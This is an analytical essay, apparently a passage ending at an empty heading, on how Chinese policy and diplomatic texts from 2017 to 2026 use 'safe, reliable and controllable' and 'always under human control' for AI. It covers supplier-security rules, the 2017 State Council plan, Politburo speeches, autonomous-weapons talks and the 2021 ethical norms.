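# "Safe, reliable and controllable" and "always under human control": what China's diplomatic texts on AI mean by control, 2017 to 2026

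## The Chinese words for control and what they can mean

Chinese leaders and ministries describe their aims for artificial intelligence (AI) in fixed phrases, two of which concern control. One is 安全、可靠、可控 (*anquan, kekao, kekong*), usually translated as "safe, reliable and controllable". The State Council, China's cabinet, wrote it into a national development plan for AI in July 2017. The other is 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control". It appeared in a Chinese code of ethics for AI in September 2021 and again in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. Xi used both phrases in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026).

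Foreign readers interpret these words differently. A researcher in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm, associates "control" with the risk that people can no longer stop or correct an advanced system. A trade lawyer who followed Chinese technology policy in the 2010s reads "controllable" as a word about foreign suppliers. A diplomat who negotiates over autonomous weapons thinks of a person deciding whether to fire. The Chinese wording gives some support to each reading, and the correct one can differ from text to text.

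### The words one by one

安全 means both "safety" and "security". English speakers often use "safety" for protection from accidents and malfunctions and "security" for protection from attackers. 安全 also appears in 国家安全, "national security". 可靠, "reliable", combines 可, "can" or "-able", with 靠, "to lean on". It is the ordinary word for a dependable machine or colleague, and of the three adjectives it has the least to do with control.

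可控 combines the same 可 with 控, "control". Like the English "controllable", it is an adjective that can be used without naming who has control. A car is controllable by its driver, a network by its administrator and a market by its regulator, but readers cannot tell from the sentence "ensure that AI is controllable" who should control it. It can also be unclear what is to be controlled, since "AI" can mean a single system, an industry or the whole course of a technology's development.

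失控 replaces the 可 in 可控 with 失, "to lose". It is usually translated as "loss of control", which in English-language debate about AI has become close to a technical term for systems that act against or beyond human direction. The everyday Chinese word is broader and can also describe cars, crowds, epidemics and tempers. When Xi spoke in 2026 of measures to forestall 失控, he gave the word no subject, so the grammar allows either a machine that escapes its operators or a situation that gets out of hand.

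By contrast, 始终处于人类控制之下 does mention a controller, 人类, or "humankind". The other words are 始终 "from beginning to end", 处于 "to be in a position", 控制 "control" and 之下 "under". The phrase excludes an AI system controlled only by itself or by other machines. But 人类 refers to the species and doesn't specify which people or institutions are in control. The controller could be a soldier, a company's engineers, a ministry, the Communist Party or the United Nations. An engineer with a working off switch could count as human control, and so could a state that governs its AI companies tightly.

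### One Chinese phrase, several English ones

Translators have also put the same Chinese phrase into English differently. In October 2018 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, and state media reported that Xi had called for AI to be 安全、可靠、可控. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, gives this as "secure, reliable, and controllable". Xi repeated the phrase at a second Politburo session on AI in April 2025. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives it as "safety, reliability, and controllability".

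安全 can be translated as "safe" or "secure". An editor's note in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session describes the choice as difficult, seldom perfect and dependent on context. The official English version of Xi's 2026 speech uses another phrase, "safe, secure and controllable", without "reliable". The English doesn't show whether the translators used both "safe" and "secure" for 安全 and dropped 可靠, or translated 可靠 as "secure".

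The Chinese phrase stayed the same while the English changed from "security" in 2018 to "safety" in 2025 and then to both, so someone who compared only the English might conclude that Beijing's position had changed. The English can also omit part of the meaning. In the same 2026 speech, Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and 安全 (发展和安全并重), a balance that the party had argued over for years. The official English, that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", leaves out the equal weight. Any argument based on a change of wording therefore has to start from the Chinese.

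### Suppliers and foreign dependence

Officials applied 可控 to computers and the companies that sold them before they applied it to AI. The phrase 安全可控, "secure and controllable", had been in use for at least five years by 2013, according to The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017). By then, Chinese commentators were calling eight American firms, including Cisco and Microsoft, the "Eight Guardian Warriors". These firms' products were used throughout the country's networks, and the old worry about them became far more pressing when the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents on American surveillance in June 2013.

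In May 2014 China's internet regulator announced that it would review the "security and controllability" (安全性和可控性) of technology in systems that affect national security. The regulator's aim, quoted in the legal researcher Ma's 2016 article *国家网络安全审查制度的保障功能及其实现路径*, was to stop suppliers from illegally controlling, interfering with or interrupting users' systems, and from illegally gathering and using their data. Control here means control over a system, which a supplier could take from its user.

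Rules for banks followed in September and December 2014; King & Wood Mallesons' *中国加强银行IT监管* gives their Chinese titles, both with 安全可控. Three lawyers at the same firm, Chen, Han and Zhang, set out what the rules demanded. Technology was secure and controllable if it let a bank keep three kinds of risk in hand:

- technical risk, meaning that a bank must not lose its ability to identify, monitor and control risk because of a product it uses;
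- outsourcing risk, such as lost technical skills, interruptions of business and leaks of information;
- supply-chain risk, where repairs and upgrades stop because a supplier or an intellectual-property dispute has cut them off.

By the end of 2019, such technology was to make up 75% of what banks used. The China Project describes further conditions, including Chinese-owned intellectual property for certain products, government-certified encryption and the deposit of source code with the banking regulator. Schaub (2015) reported panic among financial institutions and vendors, many of whom feared that the aim was to exclude foreigners. The United States challenged the rules at the World Trade Organization in March 2015, and the regulators suspended them in April, according to the trade association USITO (*CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*).

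Even then, people disagreed about what "controllable" required. The US-China Business Council's *Technology Security and IT in China* (2016) described the phrase as an ambiguous name for domestic products. Zuo Xiaodong, vice-president of the China Information Security Research Institute, told China Daily, which translated the phrase as "safe and controllable", that the purpose was to protect national security and not to oust foreign firms. Chen and colleagues thought a foreign manufacturer might qualify if it shared its intellectual property or opened a research centre in China.

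A central bank official went further than any of them. According to USITO's *PBoC Official Advocates for Resuming "Secure & Controllable" Requirements in Financial Sector*, the official explicitly tied the phrase to local products and proposed tolerating their lower quality and security defects for the time being. On that view, a product with known flaws could still count as controllable because its maker was Chinese. This was one official's article, so it doesn't establish what the phrase means in general. In *Regulatory Barriers to Digital Trade in China, and Costs to US Firms*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Sacks (2015) found both a genuine fear of foreign surveillance and a wish to build up Chinese industry.

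The best primary text from the period is a set of rules that took effect on 1 June 2017, weeks before the State Council's AI plan. Article 4 of DigiChina's *Interim Security Review Measures for Network Products and Services* (2017), a translation with the Chinese original, lists what a review of security and controllability covers. Reviewers look for risks in the product itself, including the risk that someone illegally controls, interferes with or interrupts it. They also look for supply chain risks, misuse of users' data, suppliers who exploit their customers' dependence, and any other danger to national security.

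A national standard of September 2018, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018), is more exact. Under it, a product is controllable when users can control their own data, control the product and freely choose what to use. A supplier may not manipulate the product over the network without permission, force an update on the user or maliciously cut off supply. The definition therefore specifies who should have control, the user, and protects that control from the supplier. It does not treat the product as something that can act on its own. Neither the standard nor the bank rules deal with a machine that escapes everyone's direction, although the bank rules came a little closer by addressing the risk that a bank might lose its grasp of a technology it relied on.

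The expression 自主可控, "independent and controllable", is narrower. 自主 means "acting for oneself", and the editor's note in DigiChina's *Forum* explains the whole expression as freedom from problematic foreign dependence or interference. CSET's translators wrote "autonomously controllable", which an English reader could easily mistake for a remark about autonomous machines. At the 2025 Politburo session, Xi used this expression for AI chips and foundational software. Three paragraphs later in the state media report, a passage on risks uses 安全、可靠、可控 instead. The drafters used one expression for dependence on foreign technology and another for the risks of AI, which is fair evidence that by then the three-part phrase was about more than supply.

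Specialists nonetheless disagreed about what the word meant. In DigiChina's *Forum*, the writer Kevin Neville grouped "controllability" with self-reliance, as a response to American restrictions on chips and other outside pressures. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, read the three-part phrase as a statement about AI safety, but noted that Xi had not specified which risks he meant. In 2026 Xi also used the short phrase 安全可控, earlier applied to suppliers, to open a passage on the risks of AI. Given its older history, 可控 could refer to supply wherever it appears, but that history doesn't prove that it does.

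### Official formulas

These small differences of wording matter because Chinese party leaders use set wordings, called 提法 (*tifa*) or official formulas, to pass judgements and policies to the officials who must carry them out. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, describes these formulas as an open code. Leaders announce them publicly, and officials repeat them word for word to show their loyalty. China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012) describes such phrases as "always used deliberately, never profligately". China Heritage's *Watching China Watching* discusses the 1992 work of the political scientist Michael Schoenhals, who saw this regulation of language as a form of state power.

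Drafters repeat formulas word for word because the party treats the wording as exact. Its theorists claim that the formulas are scientifically accurate, so rephrasing one changes the judgement behind it. In Wang's example from 2019, a department head at the Central Party School told a student that it was wrong to say the party had "transformed from a revolutionary party to a ruling party", although two former leaders had used those words. The approved version is much longer, and officials were not to shorten it.

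New formulas can take years to win acceptance. From 2014 Xi tried several wordings that gave security the same importance as economic growth, including the "equal weight" phrase that is missing from the English version of his 2026 speech, but other leaders did not adopt them. The party settled on "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全) only in 2020. Wang's count of the phrase in Chinese newspapers rose from 40 in 2019 to 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021.

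The same case shows how easily the method can mislead. An analyst in 2014 could not have known that the silence around Xi's wordings was resistance. This became clear six years later, when the silence ended. The absence of a phrase from one speech therefore proves little. Repetition within a single speech is also a poor measure of importance, and Wang calls identifying formulas an art rather than a science.

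"Safe, reliable and controllable" fits Wang's description well. Its wording has stayed the same, it carries the authority of the State Council and the Politburo, and lower-level officials are meant to act on it. "Always under human control" fits less clearly. It was in the 2021 domestic code of ethics before Xi put his own authority behind it. But his 2023 initiative and 2026 speech addressed foreign governments, while Wang's rules concern messages to the party's own officials. A change of wording in a diplomatic text may come from the occasion or from negotiation with other states.

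A phrase can also change in meaning while its wording stays the same. Helen Toner of CSET remarked in DigiChina's *Forum* how consistent the 2025 report was with earlier party messages, despite all the changes in the technology. The wording alone doesn't show whether officials meant the same thing by controllable AI in 2025 as they did in 2018.

### Five readings and how to tell them apart

The vocabulary and its history leave five things that "control" may mean in a Chinese text on AI.

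| Reading | Who would hold control | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People, over an AI system | The system acts against or beyond human direction, and people cannot readily stop or correct it |
| Control of use | Firms, regulators and states, over those who build and use AI | Someone uses AI to do harm, through malice or carelessness |
| Human decision over weapons | A commander or operator, over the use of force | A weapon selects and attacks a target without a human decision |
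| Political control | The party and the state, over information and companies | AI products or their makers slip out of official supervision |
| Independence from foreign suppliers | Chinese users and the Chinese state, over technology they rely on | A foreign company or government spies on, manipulates or cuts off a system |

These readings overlap. The China Project's account of Chinese internet law up to 2017 describes two aims: to keep outside powers from controlling the country's networks, and to secure the government's own power to regulate and monitor what people do online. Webster, in written testimony to the same US commission that heard Sacks, reported that Chinese leaders see some foreign technology as a potential threat to the regime's survival, a concern that involves both political control and independence from suppliers. A legal power to shut down an AI service could likewise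 be used against a runaway system, a fraudster or a dissident. A sentence about control can have more than one of these meanings, and its drafters may have intended that.

Five questions help to separate the readings in a given text.

1. Who controls? The sentence may have an operator, a company, a government or humankind as its controller, or none at all.
2. What do they control? A model's behaviour, a weapon, a supply of chips and the conduct of users are different objects.
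3. Whom do the drafters tell to act? Instructions to developers suggest engineering, instructions to ministries suggest regulation, and appeals to other states suggest diplomacy.
4. Which risks stand in the same passage? A sentence surrounded by fraud and privacy reads differently from one about systems that resist shutdown.
5. Does another official text explain the phrase? A technical standard or an authoritative commentary may define what a speech leaves vague.

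The fifth question deserves the most weight because it draws on officials' own explanations of the phrase. An explanation has to come from a body with some authority over the phrase and from around the same time as the text. The fourth question is the easiest to misuse, because Chinese policy texts often list many risks in one paragraph, and a risk mentioned near "controllable" may not be the one the word refers to.

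For "secure and controllable" in the 2017 review rules, the answers to all five questions clearly point to suppliers. The controller is the user, and the object is a network product. The rules direct a government review committee to act and suppliers to cooperate. The neighbouring risks concern supply chains and data, and the 2018 standard spells out the user's rights. For "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, even the first question is hard to answer, because the phrase doesn't say who the controller is.

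## The 2017 development plan and the 2018 Politburo session

The State Council completed its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The plan is a long programme for research, industry, defence and public services, intended to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of it has nothing to do with risk, but four phrases make control over AI an aim of policy. The table uses DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), except in the last row, which follows the Chinese text more closely.

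| Wording | Where it stands | What is to be controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 安全、可靠、可控发展, "safe, reliable, and controllable development" | Opening survey, after a list of risks | The development of AI |
| 应用上安全可控, "applications are secure and controllable" | End of a passage on research, products and industry | Applications of AI |
| 安全评估和管控能力, "security assessment and control capabilities" | Targets for 2025, beside laws and ethical norms | Not stated |
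| 规制在安全可控范围内, "regulated within a safe and controllable range" | Section on safety supervision | The development of AI |

### Four phrases in their passages

The plan uses the three-part phrase at the end of a paragraph on the uncertainties of AI. It warns that AI might change the structure of employment, strain the law and social ethics, violate personal privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. (DigiChina's translation has "legal and social theories", but the Chinese is 社会伦理, "social ethics".) It also expects AI to affect government, economic security, social stability and global governance. It therefore calls on officials to use foresight, prevention and restraint to ensure AI's "safe, reliable, and controllable development".

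None of the listed problems requires an AI system to act against its operators. The three adjectives also modify 发展, "development", so it is the process of development that has to stay controllable. That process can become uncontrollable even if every machine works as designed, for instance if employers adopt AI faster than workers can retrain. The plan's translators read the phrase this way at the time. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) connected it with risks to governance, economic security and social stability, and gave job losses as an example of the harms the government hoped to reduce.

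The shorter phrase, 安全可控, comes at the end of a passage on industry, which says China is to lead in theory, occupy the "commanding heights" of technology and keep applications secure and controllable. Regulators had used the same four characters for years in disputes over foreign suppliers, so a reader in 2017 could have taken them as a call for Chinese-made technology. The passage gives little support for that reading. It is about using AI on a large scale, and the plan discusses China's lag in chips and key equipment plainly, without the word 可控.

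The 2017 development plan sets a target of "control capabilities" for 2025. The Chinese word, 管控, combines 管, "to manage", with 控, "to control", and is common in administrative writing about things that authorities supervise and restrict. The same sentence mentions laws, regulations and ethical norms, which suggests that the term refers more to a regulator's capacities than to an engineer's ability to shut a system down.

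The section on safety supervision comes closest to explaining what "controllable" requires. The State Council calls for research on AI's effects on national security and state secrets, an early-warning mechanism, and supervision of the whole process from the design of algorithms to their use. Designers are to be accountable for their designs, and supervisors are to monitor applications. Penalties are to increase for data abuse, privacy violations and unethical conduct. Two English translations of the key sentence omit the verb 规制, "to regulate". DigiChina's has AI development fall within a "secure and controllable" sphere, and a reader who retranslated the section in a discussion of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* on the forum LessWrong wrote that development "remains safe and controllable". The Chinese verb implies a regulator, which in this section is mainly the state.

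The same sentence gives priority to the effect on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. This is strong evidence against reading "controllable" as a reference to runaway systems. If the drafters had been thinking mainly of such systems, the long-term focus was the obvious place to mention them. The evidence isn't conclusive, since "social ethics" is a broad category and the plan's section on ethics also covers relations between people and machines. The supervision section also calls for tests of how complex, uncertain and interpretable AI systems are. Those are properties of the technology, and a system that its makers cannot interpret is harder to correct. But the drafters list them together with potential economic impact and don't connect them with a loss of human control.

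The 2017 plan also sets research goals for very capable machines, with no condition about control. It calls for hybrid systems, combining people and computers, whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed human intelligence, and for brain-inspired systems capable of "intelligence growth". It uses "human in the loop" (人在回路) as a technical term for a kind of hybrid intelligence and for a driving system. The term 失控, "loss of control", does not appear, although Chinese writers had used it for runaway machine intelligence by 2015.

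Some passages of the 2017 plan treat AI as an instrument of control. According to the plan, AI would detect changes in the thinking and psychology of groups in good time and play an irreplaceable part in maintaining social stability. The plan also called for an intelligent system of monitoring, warning and control for public safety. Political control was plainly among its concerns, but these passages are about what the state could do with AI, and the term 可控 does not appear in them.

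### "Robot alienation"

One sentence in the plan's section on laws and ethics may well refer to machines that escape human control. In it, the State Council promises that China will take an active part in global AI governance and strengthen research on "major international common problems such as robot alienation [机器人异化] and safety supervision". It adds that countries should deepen their cooperation on rules and meet global challenges together. The plan does not define "robot alienation".

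异化 is the usual Chinese translation of Marx's term "alienation". In Marx's account, the things workers make become an independent and hostile power over them. Chinese philosophers who have applied the idea to AI usually mean that people are alienated. Sun (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings*, treats this as an existing or imminent risk in human-machine relations and hopes that humans and machines can evolve together. On this reading, the State Council wanted research on how robots affect human life, possibly including work, dependence and people's sense of purpose.

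The LessWrong reader looked at the characters, which separately mean "different" or "abnormal" and "transform", and guessed that the drafters meant robots that develop alien or unaligned values, meaning aims that differ from their builders' aims. The reader noted that a web search for the term turned up little apart from the plan. The reader's friend suggested that it meant the alienation of people who lose their jobs to robots.

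Job loss is the least likely of these readings, because the drafters often wrote about employment in plain words and did not need an obscure term for it. The Marxist and misaligned-robot readings overlap, since a product that has become a hostile power over its makers is, fairly literally, out of their control. In Sun's title, human beings undergo the alienation, whereas in 机器人异化 the word for robots comes directly before the word for alienation and most naturally names the thing that changes. It is reasonable to think that the drafters had in mind, at least in part, robots that turn into something their makers did not intend.

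Even so, the sentence carries limited weight. It commits China to research and cooperation but sets no requirement for developers. It does not contain 可控 ("controllable"), and it is in a different section from the passages that do. Creemers also warned that some phrases in the plan were there "to soothe ruffled feathers" in a bureaucracy that needed consensus. He did not say which, but a term that the plan uses once and does not define could be one of them.

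Chinese research on AI risk seems to have grown slowly. In *人工智能风险研究* (August 2020), Wang Yanyu, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, distinguished the risks of existing AI from those of a future "strong AI". Wang argued that existing forms of governance would struggle to contain the latter, in part because of the failure of ethical constraints and companies' self-regulation. The article appeared three years after the State Council had called for work on robot alienation, and its subtitle describes AI risk as a field of research that urgently needs opening up.

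The best evidence for reading the 2017 plan as concerned with loss of control is in its most outward-looking sentence on risk. The plan treats robot alienation, whatever the term means, as a problem that countries share, while it treats jobs, privacy and the abuse of data mainly as matters for Chinese law and administration.

### A plan for Chinese officials

The State Council issued *A New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) to provincial governments, ministries and the institutions directly under the Council, with a covering notice instructing them to carry it out. The plan was not a diplomatic text. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, describe it as a "wish list" with strong incentives attached, from which companies and local governments could choose projects. Outside the section on supervision, the plan gave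 officials few instructions on what "controllable" required them to do.

Most of the people who drafted the 2017 plan worked in science and industrial policy. At a press briefing on 21 July 2017, transcribed by 国务院新闻办 (2017), the State Council Information Office, Vice-Minister of Science and Technology Li Meng said that the engineer Xu Kuangdi and other academicians had proposed a major national AI programme in July 2016. After the leadership accepted the proposal, the science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering drafted the plan with other bodies and several hundred experts. Creemers and colleagues thought the plan reflected the interests of a science ministry that was losing influence.

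Li was also among the first to present the plan to foreigners, with a message about business. According to Zhang (2017), in China Daily's *Push for AI to strengthen global links*, Li invited companies such as Google and Amazon to open research centres in China and cooperate with Chinese firms. In March 2026, however, the newspaper published an interview with Li, by then a former vice-minister, under the headline *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026).

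The plan nevertheless gave later diplomats a fixed phrase that carried the cabinet's authority, in a document that already promised Chinese participation in global governance. It also gave them an office inside the science ministry to carry out the plan, which later created a committee on AI governance. Xi used the phrase himself before that committee published anything.

### Xi's remarks in October 2018

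On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held its ninth collective study session, on AI. At such sessions an expert lectures the leadership, and leaders can signal priorities to lower officials, according to DigiChina's introduction to its translation. The surviving text is a state media report of Xi's speech. Official media's English reports were considerably less detailed than the Chinese ones, which fits a message meant for a domestic audience.

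Most of the speech was about growth and competition. Xi wanted China to be in the front ranks of AI theory and to have AI's core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Xi expressed this concern about foreign dependence without using the three-part phrase. The phrase came much later, in a passage on people's livelihoods and social governance, after remarks on smart cities, public security and the use of AI in government decisions. Xi asked officials to do more to analyse and prevent the "potential risks" of AI's development, to protect national security and the public's interests, and to keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". In the next sentence, Xi called for research on legal, ethical and social issues and for laws, institutions and moral principles to keep development healthy.

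Xi did not repeat the 2017 plan's list of risks or replace it with anything specific, so "potential risks" could cover unemployment, fraud, foreign sabotage or a system that nobody can switch off. He also applied "controllable" to AI itself, whereas the plan had applied it to the development of AI. Xi's wording better supports the reading that "controllable" refers to how systems behave, but it may only be a shortening, since his sentence had mentioned AI's development a few words earlier.

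Gao Wen, the Peking University computer scientist who lectured at the session, sat on the advisory committee set up to help implement the plan. He later co-wrote *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an article on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's. The article traces those dangers to three sources: models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the uncontrollability of a machine's autonomous consciousness. Two of its terms, 不可靠性 and 不可控性, are negative forms of "reliable" and "controllable". One of the leadership's advisers could therefore use this vocabulary for loss of control in the strict sense. But the article appeared more than two years after the session, and state media did not report what Gao told the Politburo.

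The lecture that China's legislators heard that autumn is better documented. Tan Tieniu, a specialist in computer vision and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, listed "loss of control over security" among the social problems that AI might cause, along with losses of legal precision, moral standards, ethical order and privacy. Taken alone, the quoted phrase sounds like a warning about runaway AI.

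The rest of the lecture makes that unlikely. Tan told the legislators that general AI was still in its starting phase and that current systems were weak at abstraction and reasoning. Tan counted the belief that robots would rule the world within 30 years and enslave humans among several misconceptions that could harm the development of AI. The lecture's introduction cited a foreign report on malicious use of AI and its dangers to digital, physical and political security. The legal examples that followed the list included a robot's citizenship, copyright in works made by AI, and driverless cars. Tan called for limits on AI's applications and for regulated management. In 2018, then, Tan warned officials about loss of control while dismissing the scenario that the term now calls to mind.

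### The first outward-looking uses

Tan also linked the three adjectives to foreign policy. Tan said that a "community of shared destiny for humanity", Xi's slogan for China's vision of world order, would create a rational mechanism for AI's "secure, controllable, and reliable development". Tan was still addressing a Chinese audience, and did not say what the mechanism would be or which countries would run it.

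The pairing reappeared in a text open to foreign readers. On 17 June 2019 the governance committee created by the plan's implementation office issued the *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), or Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI. Its preamble says everyone involved in developing AI should keep it 安全可靠可控, "safe, reliable and controllable", a phrase from the domestic plan, and build a community of shared destiny for humanity, one of China's main diplomatic slogans. The announcement gave promoting global AI governance as one reason for setting up the committee.

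Its content was still close to the plan's. The committee placed the phrase after a call to coordinate development and governance and before sustainable growth. Under the first of eight principles, it asked developers to avoid accidental misuse and prohibited abuse and malicious use (滥用、恶用), all of which are things people do with AI. "Safe and controllable" was also the name of one of the principles. The official announcement reversed the last two adjectives, as Tan had done, while the principles kept the 2017 order. These variations suggest that the wording was not yet as fixed as official formulas usually are.

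There is little evidence that Chinese leaders repeated the phrase directly to foreign audiences in these years. Xi sent a letter to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in September 2018, six weeks before the Politburo session, which according to Tan's summary stressed AI's benefits for the economy, public services and city management. The summary may omit parts of the letter, and a congratulatory letter is unlikely to contain warnings. Still, the 2019 principles are the clearest outward-looking use of the phrase before 2021, and they came from an expert committee under the science ministry rather than from a head of state or a diplomat addressing other governments.

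### What "controllable" most likely meant

These texts rarely specify who exercises control. The 2017 plan did so in its section on supervision, where a regulator was to oversee designers and users. The object of control changed more, from the development of AI and its applications in 2017 to AI itself in Xi's speech and the 2019 principles. The plan and the speech gave instructions to officials, while the principles addressed developers and others who work with AI. None of the three proposed that other states accept a rule about human control.

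The risks named nearby best support reading "control" as control of use in a broad sense, in which the state steers how quickly and for what purposes people adopt AI, and punishes those who misuse it. The plan's discussion of risk is mainly about jobs, privacy, data and law, and Xi's one sentence on risk leads into law and ethics. The plan's passage on military technology is only about using AI to strengthen command, war-gaming and equipment, so it does not support a reading about human decisions over weapons. Roberts and colleagues found that Chinese officials were worried about human control of AI weapons, but the officials said so in other settings. Independence from foreign suppliers was a major goal of both the plan and the speech, under different wording.

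The only official explanation is the supervision section, which sets out what the state should oversee but doesn't define "controllable". Loss of control could therefore have been one of the dangers officials were supposed to watch for. Judging by the mention of robot alienation, the drafters had probably come across a similar idea, and Gao's later article shows how easily a Chinese scientist could express it in the same vocabulary. But no text from 2017 to 2020 connects loss of control to the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", so anyone who reads the phrase as a commitment to prevent it is relying on later documents.

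## Human control in arms talks and ethical codes from 2018

Chinese officials kept the word "controllable" and added "human control" beside it. China's diplomats were writing about human control over weapons by April 2018. In September 2021, an expert committee under the science ministry applied the idea to all kinds of AI in a code of ethics, which contains the earliest known official use of the full phrase 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control". In November 2022, Chinese diplomats used the phrase in a paper on AI ethics for an arms conference.

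### "Meaningful human control" over weapons

The arms talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty on weapons that may be excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its members can add protocols on particular weapons, as they did for blinding lasers. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2013, and a group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017, according to Boulanin in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The underlying question was whether such weapons needed a new binding rule.

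Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons based their case on "meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) asked governments to define these weapons as systems that operate without such control in the "critical functions" of identifying and selecting targets and applying force to them. On this definition, a person has to control both the choice of target and the attack, so launching a machine and being able to call it back might not be enough.

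Governments have disagreed about how much control is necessary and what it consists of. *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su, 2023), a Tsinghua University report on the coalitions in this debate, describes differences over the technical, operational and decision-making sides of control. The clearest split was between developed countries led by the United States and a group of thirteen developing countries that did not include China.

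China objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" before it adopted similar language. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) asked for a strict definition of the human role and dismissed that phrase and "human judgement" as vague substitutes. The delegation also doubted that weapons that act alone could tell soldiers from civilians, held that they could not make proportionate decisions, and supported a binding protocol on their use. Its complaint about vagueness applies equally well to much of what Chinese officials later wrote about human control.

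### The 2018 position paper

For the talks of April 2018, in which 84 countries took part by the count of Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, China submitted a definition of its own. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes its five features:

- lethality;
- autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or has control during the entire execution of a task;
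- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

Few weapons would meet this description. As Kania points out, a highly autonomous weapon would fall outside it if a person had even a limited part in the operation, or if the weapon had a failsafe for shutting it down. In 2011 the Chinese military's own dictionary defined an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. On 13 April 2018 the delegation announced that China wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest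 for autonomous drone swarms. Kania concluded that Beijing was keeping its options open.

Chinese delegates defended the definition in interviews for a study quoted in a forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*. The study's authors thought the definition set an extremely high threshold for regulation. The delegates did not consider it narrow, because they expected rapid technical progress to make such weapons a real prospect soon. A summary of the April talks in the library of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists similar definitions proposed by others, including a system under no human control after activation and one that enters a "complex adaptive self-learning mode" after launch.

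Whatever the motives behind it, the definition helps show what China meant by control. Under the autonomy feature, a weapon falls outside the category if a person controls any part of its task. The campaigners required that person to choose the target, but China did not. The features on termination and evolution describe loss of control in the strict sense, in which nobody can stop the machine and it acquires abilities its makers did not foresee. The drafters wrote of killing "caused by breakaway from human control" and recommended interaction between humans and machines to prevent it. This wording is much plainer than "robot alienation" in the 2017 plan. But the drafters were describing a weapon, and the harm they named was indiscriminate killing.

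Kania gives another reason to take this concern seriously. China's military command culture values centralised control and discourages giving even human subordinates much autonomy, so the armed forces have their own motive for wanting weapons they can control. Kania judged that they were less troubled by having a person "on the loop", supervising the machine, instead of "in the loop", directly controlling it.

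### The code of ethics of September 2021

Within China, the older term "controllability" was still in use. The science ministry's expert committee published its governance principles in June 2019, and an English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), appeared the same day. The text on the website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (2019) has "safety, reliability and controllability". The translators adapted other passages for foreign readers, writing of the UN's sustainable development goals where the Chinese text mentions only sustainable development, but they did not add "human" to "controllability". In the China Daily article *New principles in place for future AI growth*, Zhang (2019) described the aim as "safe, controllable and responsible use", which applies control to the use of AI.

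Two years later the same committee named a controller. On 25 September 2021 it published a set of ethical norms, intended to carry out the 2017 plan and to spell out the 2019 principles. Article 3 contains six basic requirements, one of which has the heading 确保可控可信, "ensure controllability and trustworthiness". In the translation, CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the committee lists what humans must be able to do:

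- make decisions with full autonomy;
- accept or refuse services that AI provides;
- withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time;
- terminate the operation of an AI system at any time.

The passage ends with the instruction to ensure that AI is always under human control. This was the first time in the texts that descend from the 2017 plan that an official body explained 可控 by saying who should have control and what they should be able to do with it. The committee had some authority to explain the word, since it had written the 2019 principles and Article 23 of the norms made it responsible for interpreting the norms. But it was explaining "controllable and trustworthy", not the full three-part phrase that the State Council and Xi had used.

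The committee gave these rights to 人类 (humankind), but only an individual can refuse a service or stop using a chatbot. Later articles in the Chinese text show that the committee had users in mind. Suppliers must give users a simple way to choose or leave an AI mode, and anyone who uses AI must respect other people's right not to use it. Stopping a system is different, because closing an app does not shut down the model behind it. Article 17 comes closest to covering this. It tells suppliers to guard against systemic failures and be ready to help "relevant parties" (相关主体) intervene in AI systems in accordance with the law. Those parties could be operators, business customers or regulators.

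The risks mentioned alongside the phrase are mostly everyday ones. The official announcement mentions public concern about privacy, prejudice, discrimination and fairness, and the articles on use prohibit illegal and harmful applications. The committee asked readers neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks, and it did not discuss machines that resist their operators. The norm does exclude runaway AI by implication, since a right to stop a system at any time would be worthless if the system could prevent it, but its main subject is a person's freedom in dealing with automated services. According to CSET's introduction, the committee did not specify how to enforce the norms or any penalty for breaking them.

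### Weapons that people can suspend

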